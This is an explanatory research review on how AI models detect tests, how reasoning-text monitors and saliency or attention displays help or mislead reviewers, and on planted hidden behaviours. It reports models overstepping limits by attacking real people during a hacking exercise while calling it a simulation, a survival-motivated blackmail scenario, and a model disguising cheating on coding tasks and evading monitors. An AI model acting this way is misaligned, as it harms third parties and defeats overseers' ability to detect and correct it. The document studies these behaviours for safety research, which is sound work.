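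Researchers can also change a model's internal state without changing the prompt. Heidari and colleagues pushed open models in the "evaluator" direction, and signs of awareness in their answers rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way made little difference, as the models already rarely mentioned tests. This experiment measured only what the models said, but Devbunova describes one that measured behaviour. Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in evaluations, then found a direction in its internal state whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Behaviour that arises without such training may be harder to remove cleanly. Strong pushes can also damage a model (Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing), so such tests need random pushes for comparison, as with the role probes.

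A single awareness score can't summarize all this. Nayan and colleagues compared measures of how well models detect tests, how they react to them and how far they can be steered. Across models, only one of the 15 correlations was significant, though it was strong (−0.79). Models that were better at detecting tests were less resistant to changes in framing. Neither of these two measures reliably predicted how far a model could be steered.

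### Mistaking real people for a simulation

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

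In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation was therefore, at least sometimes, more of an excuse than a reason for attacking. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

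Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that reviewers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when it follows a line like "this is only a simulation" in the transcript. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in this situation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible.

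### Building tests from real use

To make AISI's simulations more convincing, Souly and colleagues recorded how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, communicates with the company's servers, and reproduced the agent's tools and its way of managing long sessions. A second model played the user and supplied the tool results, as in Petri.

They then separated two sources of suspicion, the environment and the task. They took logs of their own staff's Claude Code sessions, had a model summarise the task in each, and ran those tasks in the simulation. If a model can tell these runs from the original logs, the environment reveals that it is a test. If it can't, but still recognises the sabotage scenarios in the same environment, the suspicion comes from the task.

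Most models, when shown a real session and a simulated one with an ordinary task, picked out the simulation less than half the time. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, did so 62% of the time. Every model still rated the sabotage scenarios as more like tests than the real sessions. The new environment did make these scenarios look more realistic, since Sonnet 4.5 picked Petri's original version as the more artificial of the two 74% of the time.

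These results are limited because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, and Li and colleagues later showed that the writer's style affects such judgments. The simulation program could also rewind a conversation and try again when the model said it was suspicious, so rates that count only the final attempt understate how often the model voiced suspicion. The results cover only models from 2025. The institute found no sabotage, but a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be noticed would have passed.

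A test built from a real conversation can still show signs of being a test. Williams, Raymond and Carroll at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model being tested write a new one. When Li and colleagues tried this, the model that had written the original replies still influenced how test-like the conversation looked, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested.

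Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because models have rarely encountered the situations that most worry safety researchers in real use. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the same tasks later occur in deployment, since the model would be equally suspicious there. Designers can check whether it is once they have real sessions. Until then, they can test whether several models can tell their scenarios from real logs before using them, because a person's sense of what looks realistic is not enough. They can also run each scenario with and without a line announcing a test. If the behaviour changes as much as Fable 5.2's did, the result from the announced version is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

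## Reading a model's reasoning: which steps people think matter

Much of what researchers know about models' suspicion of tests comes from reasoning text, which developers also use for routine oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called this use a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Often a second language model reads the text and flags what it finds, which *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring. After OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said such a monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

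That account of the incident comes from *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), which lists five conditions for this kind of oversight. The model must write out its reasoning and need it for hard tasks. The text must be readable, and it must match what the model actually computed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must reveal more than watching the model's actions alone.

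Even when a model hasn't mistaken someone else's text for its own reasoning, a person who wants to explain its answer still has to work out which sentences in the reasoning affected which others. If they trace a bad decision to the wrong sentence, they may fix the wrong thing.

### The AI narrative test

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They say that a later sentence causally depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier one, and nothing else, changes the meaning of what the model writes at the later position. In symbols, let $R$ stand for the question and every sentence before the target $s_t$, and let $W(R)$ be the sentence the model writes next. Then, for an earlier sentence $s_c$,

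$$s_t\text{ depends on }s_c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad W(R\setminus s_c)\not\approx W(R)$$

Here $R\setminus s_c$ is the same text without $s_c$, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning". The sentence just before the target doesn't count, because the model would write it again. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0 so that chance couldn't change the sentence. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and they used only clear cases. They checked 200 of the model's ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

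One question in the test concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. How many metres is that? After six sentences of reasoning, the model writes the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
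| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | A remark about understanding the components first |

As a hint, they also saw that the changed sentence would begin "So first, maybe I should find". The correct answer is C. Without that sentence, the model starts planning where it would otherwise have listed a fact. B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres, but that figure is also in the question, so the model still has it when B is removed.

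### What 80 people got right

The researchers had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They then made 50 questions like the one about James from the models' reasoning texts. All 80 participants had a degree and could earn a bonus for a high score. They averaged 29.0%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A science background, experience with AI and taking longer over a question made no significant difference.

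Agreement among participants did not reliably indicate a correct answer either. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Someone picking at random would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time.

Participants were right much more often on DeepSeek's text (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). The Qwen figure is below chance, which suggests that something in Qwen's text drew people towards the wrong sentences. However, everybody answered the same 50 questions, roughly half from each model, so a different set of questions might give a different gap.

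Some of the popular wrong answers show what may have misled people. In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most people chose the sentence saying "four times as many". The model had repeated that fact just before the target, so removing the earlier sentence had no effect. The sentence giving Seattle's 20 sheep was the influential one.

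In another example, the model works out that some glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the model's first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model stated its total instead of questioning it. Most people thought the question depended on the calculation of the discounted price, and they probably couldn't have worked out the right answer from the meaning of the text.

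### Doubts about the test

The sheep question also shows that deletion handles repeated facts poorly. A participant who picks the right fact but the wrong copy of it gets no credit, even though they understood the arithmetic.

The sums were also very easy for the models, since both solved all of them. On sums this easy, a model can vary its next sentence and still reach the right answer. The test is to identify what changes that next sentence, so someone could fail it and still explain well how the model got from three sprints to 540 metres.

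Deletion also leaves a text that the model would probably not have written itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* that such edits can distort the results. They inserted sentences into models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the text around them in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences with a similar purpose that the model generated at that point. The handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. These were insertions, so the size of the problem for deletions is unknown. At temperature 0, a trivial change can also switch the model between two almost equally probable continuations, and the test counts this as a full causal dependence.

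Finally, an explanation usually involves more than one sentence, and several sentences may matter only in combination. Levy and colleagues reply that their task was easier, since participants had to find only one dependency and had a hint. That is fair, but finding one link between sentences is a different skill from understanding the overall argument. The results are good evidence that people can't trace the links reliably, but little evidence of whether they understand the argument as a whole.

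### Resampling instead of deleting

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used harder problems and measured effects on the final answer. They chose ten competition-style maths questions that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each sentence $S$ in its reasoning, they let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. They discarded continuations where the model wrote much the same sentence again, and compared the answers:

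$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$T$ is the replacement sentence, $A'$ is the answer that follows it, and $A$ is the answer with $S$ in place. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if $A'$ and $A$ have the same distribution and grows as their distributions diverge. For example, suppose the model answers 19 in 50% of runs without $S$ and 90% of runs with it, and answers 20 in the rest. The importance of $S$ is then 0.51.

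One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. In the thirteenth sentence of its reasoning, it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and from there it usually reached the right answer, 19. Across the problems, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps had more influence than recalled facts or calculations. A calculation often follows from an earlier plan, so it adds little. This fits the sprint example, and it suggests that a reviewer who carefully checks the arithmetic may be looking at the less influential sentences.

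Bogdan and colleagues also measured a sentence's influence through attention, and by blocking attention to one sentence at a time. These measures correlated with the resampling results at only about 0.2, or 0.34 for blocking attention between nearby sentences. Which sentences count as important therefore depends on the measure. The participants in the narrative test might have done better against another measure, but nobody has tried this.

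A model often repeats an idea later in its reasoning after someone removes it, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed away. In the blackmail scenario, four models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003), though most reviewers would take them as the motive. Sentences that planned the threat mattered more. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that people also give reasons that did not drive their behaviour, but a colleague's account of their motives isn't usually the main evidence in a safety review.

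Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added longer and longer parts of this reasoning to a prompt with no hint. The wrong answer became more common, usually gradually. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, and a reader is very unlikely to notice doubts that the model didn't write down.

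### Language models as readers

The closest follow-ups from 2026 use language models as the readers instead of people. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's "advantage", the change in the probability that the model reaches its original answer from before the step to after it, estimating both probabilities from 50 continuations. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The probability didn't change the first time, but it rose from about 52% to 94% the second time because the model had found a sign error.

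Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set changed the probability by a clear margin. Easy problems, such as those in GSM8K, were less likely to contain such a step, which supports the objection to easy sums. The best untrained judge scored between a ninth and a sixth of the ceiling set by measurement noise. A judge trained for the task reached roughly half the ceiling when the final answer was wrong but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right, so mistakes are apparently easier to spot than the step that made a solution work.

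A step in a logical calculation can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because the model would always have written it. Some of the judges' errors may therefore come from rating steps by how necessary they are, which is a reasonable but different measure of importance.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as important if the model could not reach the correct answer without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, told important steps from removable ones at most 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Probes on the internal state of the model that wrote the text were right at least 80% of the time. The labels came from a method that also used internal signals, which may favour the probes. Still, the two studies together suggest that people in the narrative test weren't simply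 careless, since some of what they needed to know may not be recoverable from the text.

### Explaining an answer and spotting an intention

This weakens the case for using reasoning text to reconstruct how a model arrived at an answer. *State over Tokens* (2025), a follow-up by Levy and co-authors, points out that the text can present a valid path to the solution without faithfully describing what produced it.

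The other use is to look for an openly stated intention, and the narrative test isn't relevant to that. A reviewer who reads that a model plans to threaten someone with exposure doesn't need to know which earlier sentence led to the plan. In the blackmail scenario, the reviewer could be right to raise the alarm even if they misunderstood the model's motive.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures this second use directly. It compares monitors that see only a model's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. The monitors had to detect behavior such as cheating on impossible coding problems or taking destructive actions. Those that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

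However, this advantage depends on what the model writes. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all. The gap mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was longer. Astra was also harder to monitor because, when it cheated on the coding problems, it often described the workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. On some health questions, information added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though partly for reasons largely unrelated to openness.

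These results come from tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything. When OpenAI did ask, Astra could sometimes evade its monitors.

The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases. It also measured how hard a maths problem the model can solve without any reasoning text. A monitor has less to read when a model doesn't need to write out as much of its reasoning. On a scale based on solving time, Astra reached 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

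Reading a model's reasoning still catches things that its answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor reading only open models' answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning text acknowledged a misleading hint's influence. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

People also have trouble with the second use when the text is long or they agree with the answer. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) focused on different parts of the reasoning and found long texts overwhelming. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's answer examined its reasoning less closely. It therefore makes sense to have automated monitors read the reasoning first, provided they also have access to the model's actions and report empty or very short reasoning as missing evidence, not as a sign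 that nothing is wrong.

To find out why a model did something, a reviewer should resample its reasoning from the sentences they suspect mattered. A typical response in the *Thought Anchors* experiments has 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each would take 14,400 runs. Testing only a few sentences takes less compute, but they should include plans and changes of direction as well as the sentence that sounds most like a confession.

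## Attention maps and saliency maps as aids to reviewers

Resampling a model's reasoning takes a lot of compute unless a reviewer already knows which sentences to test, and people are poor at guessing which ones matter. A display that marks the influential parts of a text could help reviewers choose. The simplest is an attention map, which shades each earlier token by the attention weight it receives from a later one. Saliency maps look similar but are meant to estimate how much each token influenced the answer.

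### Attention sinks

In most language models, the attention map is darkest on the first token, whatever that token is. Some full stops and line breaks are dark too. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) traces attention sinks to the rule that a head's attention weights must add up to one. For example, a head that attends to opening brackets has nothing to fetch in a sentence without brackets, but its weights must still add up to one. The weight does the least harm on a token whose value vector adds almost nothing.

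Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, a start marker, "Paris" and "is", and their values are the single numbers 0, 3 and 1. The weights come from the matching scores between query and key:

| Situation | Matching scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to fetch | 4, 0, 0 | 96.5%, 1.8%, 1.8% | 0.07 |
| Nothing to fetch, no start marker | –, 0, 0 | –, 50%, 50% | 2 |
| "Paris" is needed | 4, 8, 0 | 1.8%, 98.2%, 0.03% | 2.9 |

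In the first row, the start marker gets nearly all the attention but contributes nothing. Without it, the head would needlessly add 2 to the internal state. In the third row, "Paris" matches so well that it outweighs the start marker.

A sink can therefore be necessary to the model without carrying any information about the text. Rizwan and colleagues recount an earlier finding that a model breaks down when the software drops the first few tokens from the model's memory, and recovers if the software keeps just four of them. A reviewer who deletes the first word of a prompt and reruns the model would not see this breakdown, because the new first word becomes the sink.

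In GPT-2, the attention sink depends almost entirely on the token's position rather than on the word. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that, on average, 56% of later tokens' attention went to the first position. When they blanked out the first token's embedding but kept its position code, 99.7% of that attention remained. When they gave the token the second position's code, only 3% remained. Other models have sinks despite lacking some of the parts that produce the one in GPT-2, so their sinks must form in other ways.

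### Where the attention goes

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where attention goes in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, on 100 extracts of 2,048 tokens from novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, and 84% did in one early layer. Oskin's broad definition of a sink includes the first 64 positions, every line break and any token that took more than 5% of the attention. Some of these tokens may have held useful content, so 60% is probably too high for sinks in the narrow sense. Rizwan and colleagues cite a measurement of the first token alone, which got 46.7% of the attention in a model with 15 billion parameters.

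About half of Oskin's non-sink attention went to the nearest 64 tokens, and 18.4% went to content words further back. That 18.4% is only about 7% of all attention, but it is the part a reviewer would most like to see when looking for the passage behind an answer.

Oskin also took the attention that a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the layers tested, this harmed the model's predictions more than switching the head off. That fits the explanation above, since a head made to attend to irrelevant tokens adds noise.

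### Extreme internal values

Many sinks also have massive activations, meaning that a few of the numbers in the token's internal state are thousands of times larger than usual. In an early layer of Mistral-7B, the internal state vector of the first line break was 712 times as long as that of a typical token. Later line breaks, which look the same to a reader, had vectors of ordinary length.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these values lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write the huge numbers into the token's internal state. Before each attention step, the model rescales every internal state to a standard length, which shrinks the other numbers in that token's state to almost nothing. The attention heads therefore receive nearly identical inputs from tokens with massive activations, whatever the words were,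 and a head can learn to attend to that one fixed pattern.

The first token goes through this process so reliably because it can attend only to itself, so attention always transforms it in the same way. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed first. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed in training, like some of the glitch tokens.

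To find out whether sinks need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The sink ratio in the table is, roughly, the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token:

| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio | Largest internal value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
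| Rescaling replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions far into a text | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| A gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |

The second and third rows keep the sinks while greatly reducing the extreme values, and the fourth does the opposite. The model predicts text about equally well in every case. The gate in the last row lets a head reduce its output to almost nothing, so the head no longer needs a sink. Rizwan and colleagues report that some production models already use such gates, so the first token may be less prominent in their attention maps.

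The table is compatible with other experiments that seem to contradict it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that removing the source of the massive activations from a finished Llama 3 model also removed the sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared GPT-2, Pythia and Llama and found that the causal link depends on the architecture. A finished model may rely on massive activations for its sinks, even though a model trained without them learns to form sinks in another way.

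A reviewer can't tell how important part of a prompt is from how much attention it receives. The planted triggers mattered even though the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them. Measures that include the value vectors, such as the dominance score for adversarial suffixes, avoid the simplest version of mistaking attention for importance. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, suggest another improvement, which is to subtract what a head does on average and look only at what is unusual about the present text.

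### Gradients and removals

Saliency maps start from a particular answer $y$ and give every token a score for its influence on that answer. Gradient methods calculate how much the answer's probability would change if the token's embedding $\mathbf{e}_k$ changed very slightly. Two common scores are

$$\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_k}\log p(y\mid x)\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{e}_k\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_k}\log p(y\mid x)$$

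The first is the length of the gradient, and the second multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself. Both are quick to compute, because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens at once. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which may be zero even where a large change would have an effect. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and the model's score equals that number up to 1 and stays at 1 above it. If the number is 3, the gradient is zero, although setting the number to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a more careful version, average the gradient on the way from 0 to 3. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

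Removal methods directly measure how the output changes when part of the input is removed. They take many runs and can miss a fact that the text repeats. Shapley values deal with repetition by averaging a token's effect over many selections of the other tokens. If either of two copies is enough for the answer, each copy gets half the credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats this splitting as a separate failure, because an instruction repeated many times in a prompt can look minor everywhere it appears.

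### A password hidden in a long text

Nobody knows the true influence of each word in an ordinary prompt, so it is hard to check a saliency map. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, got around this by hiding the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and asking a model for the password. Once the model had answered correctly, they calculated the saliency map for the answer. Only the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question should matter, so they measured the share of the total score that fell on those parts:

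$$\text{hit ratio}=\frac{\text{score on system prompt, hidden sentence and question}}{\text{score on the whole text}}$$

They tested seven existing methods on texts of up to 4,000 tokens and six of them on longer ones. These are some of the hit ratios for a version of Mistral-7B:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
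| Length of the gradient | 10.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Embedding times gradient | 13.6% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Shapley values | 15.5% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| AtMan (turns down attention to parts of the text) | 20.2% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| AT2 (predicts removal effects from attention) | 20.4% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO (the proposed repair) | 45.3% | 27.8% | 15.4% |

At 3,000 tokens, the two gradient methods were hardly better than giving every token the same score. Much of the misplaced score went to words such as "the" and "of" and to sentence and paragraph breaks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes similar errors in short texts. It examines cases where the model copied the right answer from the text but none of the five highest-scoring tokens matched that answer. In about a third of these cases, the top scores went to punctuation, common words or standard phrases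 such as "Fact:".

The hit ratio makes the maps look somewhat worse than they are. At 10,000 tokens, the relevant parts make up only 0.72% of the text, so AT2's hit ratio of 5.6% means relevant tokens scored about eight times as high as irrelevant ones on average. A reader might still notice the darker passage. But the question also counts as relevant, so a map could get a good hit ratio by marking the question even if it missed the password.

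The repair, attention bias optimisation (ABO), grew out of an experiment with contradictory passwords. The model preferred the first one in the text, but when Zhang and colleagues artificially increased the attention to the second, the probability of that answer rose from about 14% to 40%. ABO turns this into a saliency method. It adds an adjustable number $\beta_k$ to the matching score of token $k$ in every head and layer, and searches for the numbers that minimise

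$$-\log p_{\beta}(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_k\sigma(\beta_k)$$

The first term rewards numbers that make the model's answer more probable. The second penalises large numbers, using $\sigma$ to map each one to the range from 0 to 1. Only tokens that make the answer more probable should therefore keep a high $\beta_k$, which is the token's saliency score.

ABO also did better in a test closer to what reviewers need. The researchers deleted the 95% of tokens with the lowest scores from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about what was left. It answered 51.2% correctly with ABO's scores and 36.2% with AT2's. When only 10% of the tokens were deleted, accuracy was about 82% with either method.

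Still, about 85% of ABO's score fell on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. The search also takes extra computation for every answer, and its results vary between runs. It measures which tokens would support the answer if the model attended to them more, which may include tokens the model barely used. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a model that gave too little weight to "remaining" in a question about a dance class and corrected its answer when they increased its attention to that word. The same change corrected 45 of 50 similar mistakes. But people chose which words to boost, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the map would have found them.

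### How people read highlighted words

Even an accurate map can mislead the person looking at it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews. The background colour of each word indicated how important it supposedly was to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. For each sentence, participants rated how important one word was to the model, from 1 to 7.

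The colours were random. If people had read only the colour, the properties of the word itself should have made no difference to their ratings. Colour did have by far the largest effect, but other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- People gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to words with a strong positive or negative meaning.
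- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the experiment.
- The same colour seemed less important when other words in the sentence had stronger colours.

A second experiment used German sentences and a fact-checking task, and a third used scores from integrated gradients instead of random ones. Besides colour, only word length had a significant effect in all three. The effect of emotional words appeared only in the first, but comments from some participants in both the English and German studies showed that they had mixed in their own opinions of what mattered.

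Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. Replacing the colours with equal-width bars above the words removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted errors removed the upward drift but introduced a different word-length error. Most of the other effects remained under both corrections.

The participants were not trained auditors, and nobody asked them to find a fault in a model. Even so, the results suggest that readers tend to discount short words, and saliency methods wrongly marked many short words in the password test. A poor map may therefore look more sensible than it is. Readers may also discount a short word that decides the answer, such as the planted trigger "pls".

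### Displays of internal features

Another kind of display shows what is active inside the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state down into a few active "features" from a large collection. One feature might respond to mentions of nuclear weapons, for example. For each feature, the display shows a short description and the texts where it is most active.

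Most tests of such displays on people have asked whether users like and understand them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five PhD students used a program called SAEfarer for half an hour to study a model that sorts news articles. They gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as good, but complained that some features made no sense and that the text snippets were too short to judge whether the model had made a mistake. The feature for nuclear weapons also responded, more weakly, to international conflict in general, and a user who saw only the strongest examples would miss this. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested understanding and usability of another display with 12 students, and neither study planted a fault for the participants to find.

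The interface in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also highlights the tokens where a feature is active, so its users may misjudge long and short words as Schuff and colleagues' participants did.

The tests that do involve finding faults have used AI agents in place of human auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models with hidden behaviours planted by their makers. Tools that read the models' internal states sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it did best with tools that need only the model's prompts and answers. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't improve the agent's results.

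*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function for generating random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the researchers' program renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

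The researchers collected many such edits, some with a large effect and some with little or none, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which was which. It could read the conversation and use one of three tools, including a display of active features. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tool outputs usually included both the word and the behaviour, but almost never showed whether one caused the other. Role probes have a similar limitation.

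People might use these tools better than an AI agent does, but there is little evidence of that so far. Running the edited prompt is more reliable, and Karvonen and colleagues' program does this for $1 to $2 per investigation, with 5 to 15 edits. The program tests only the explanations that the investigating model generates, so a saliency map could add some that nobody suspected. Before relying on a map, a reviewer can repeat the password test on documents of the same kind and length and see whether the hidden sentence stands out.
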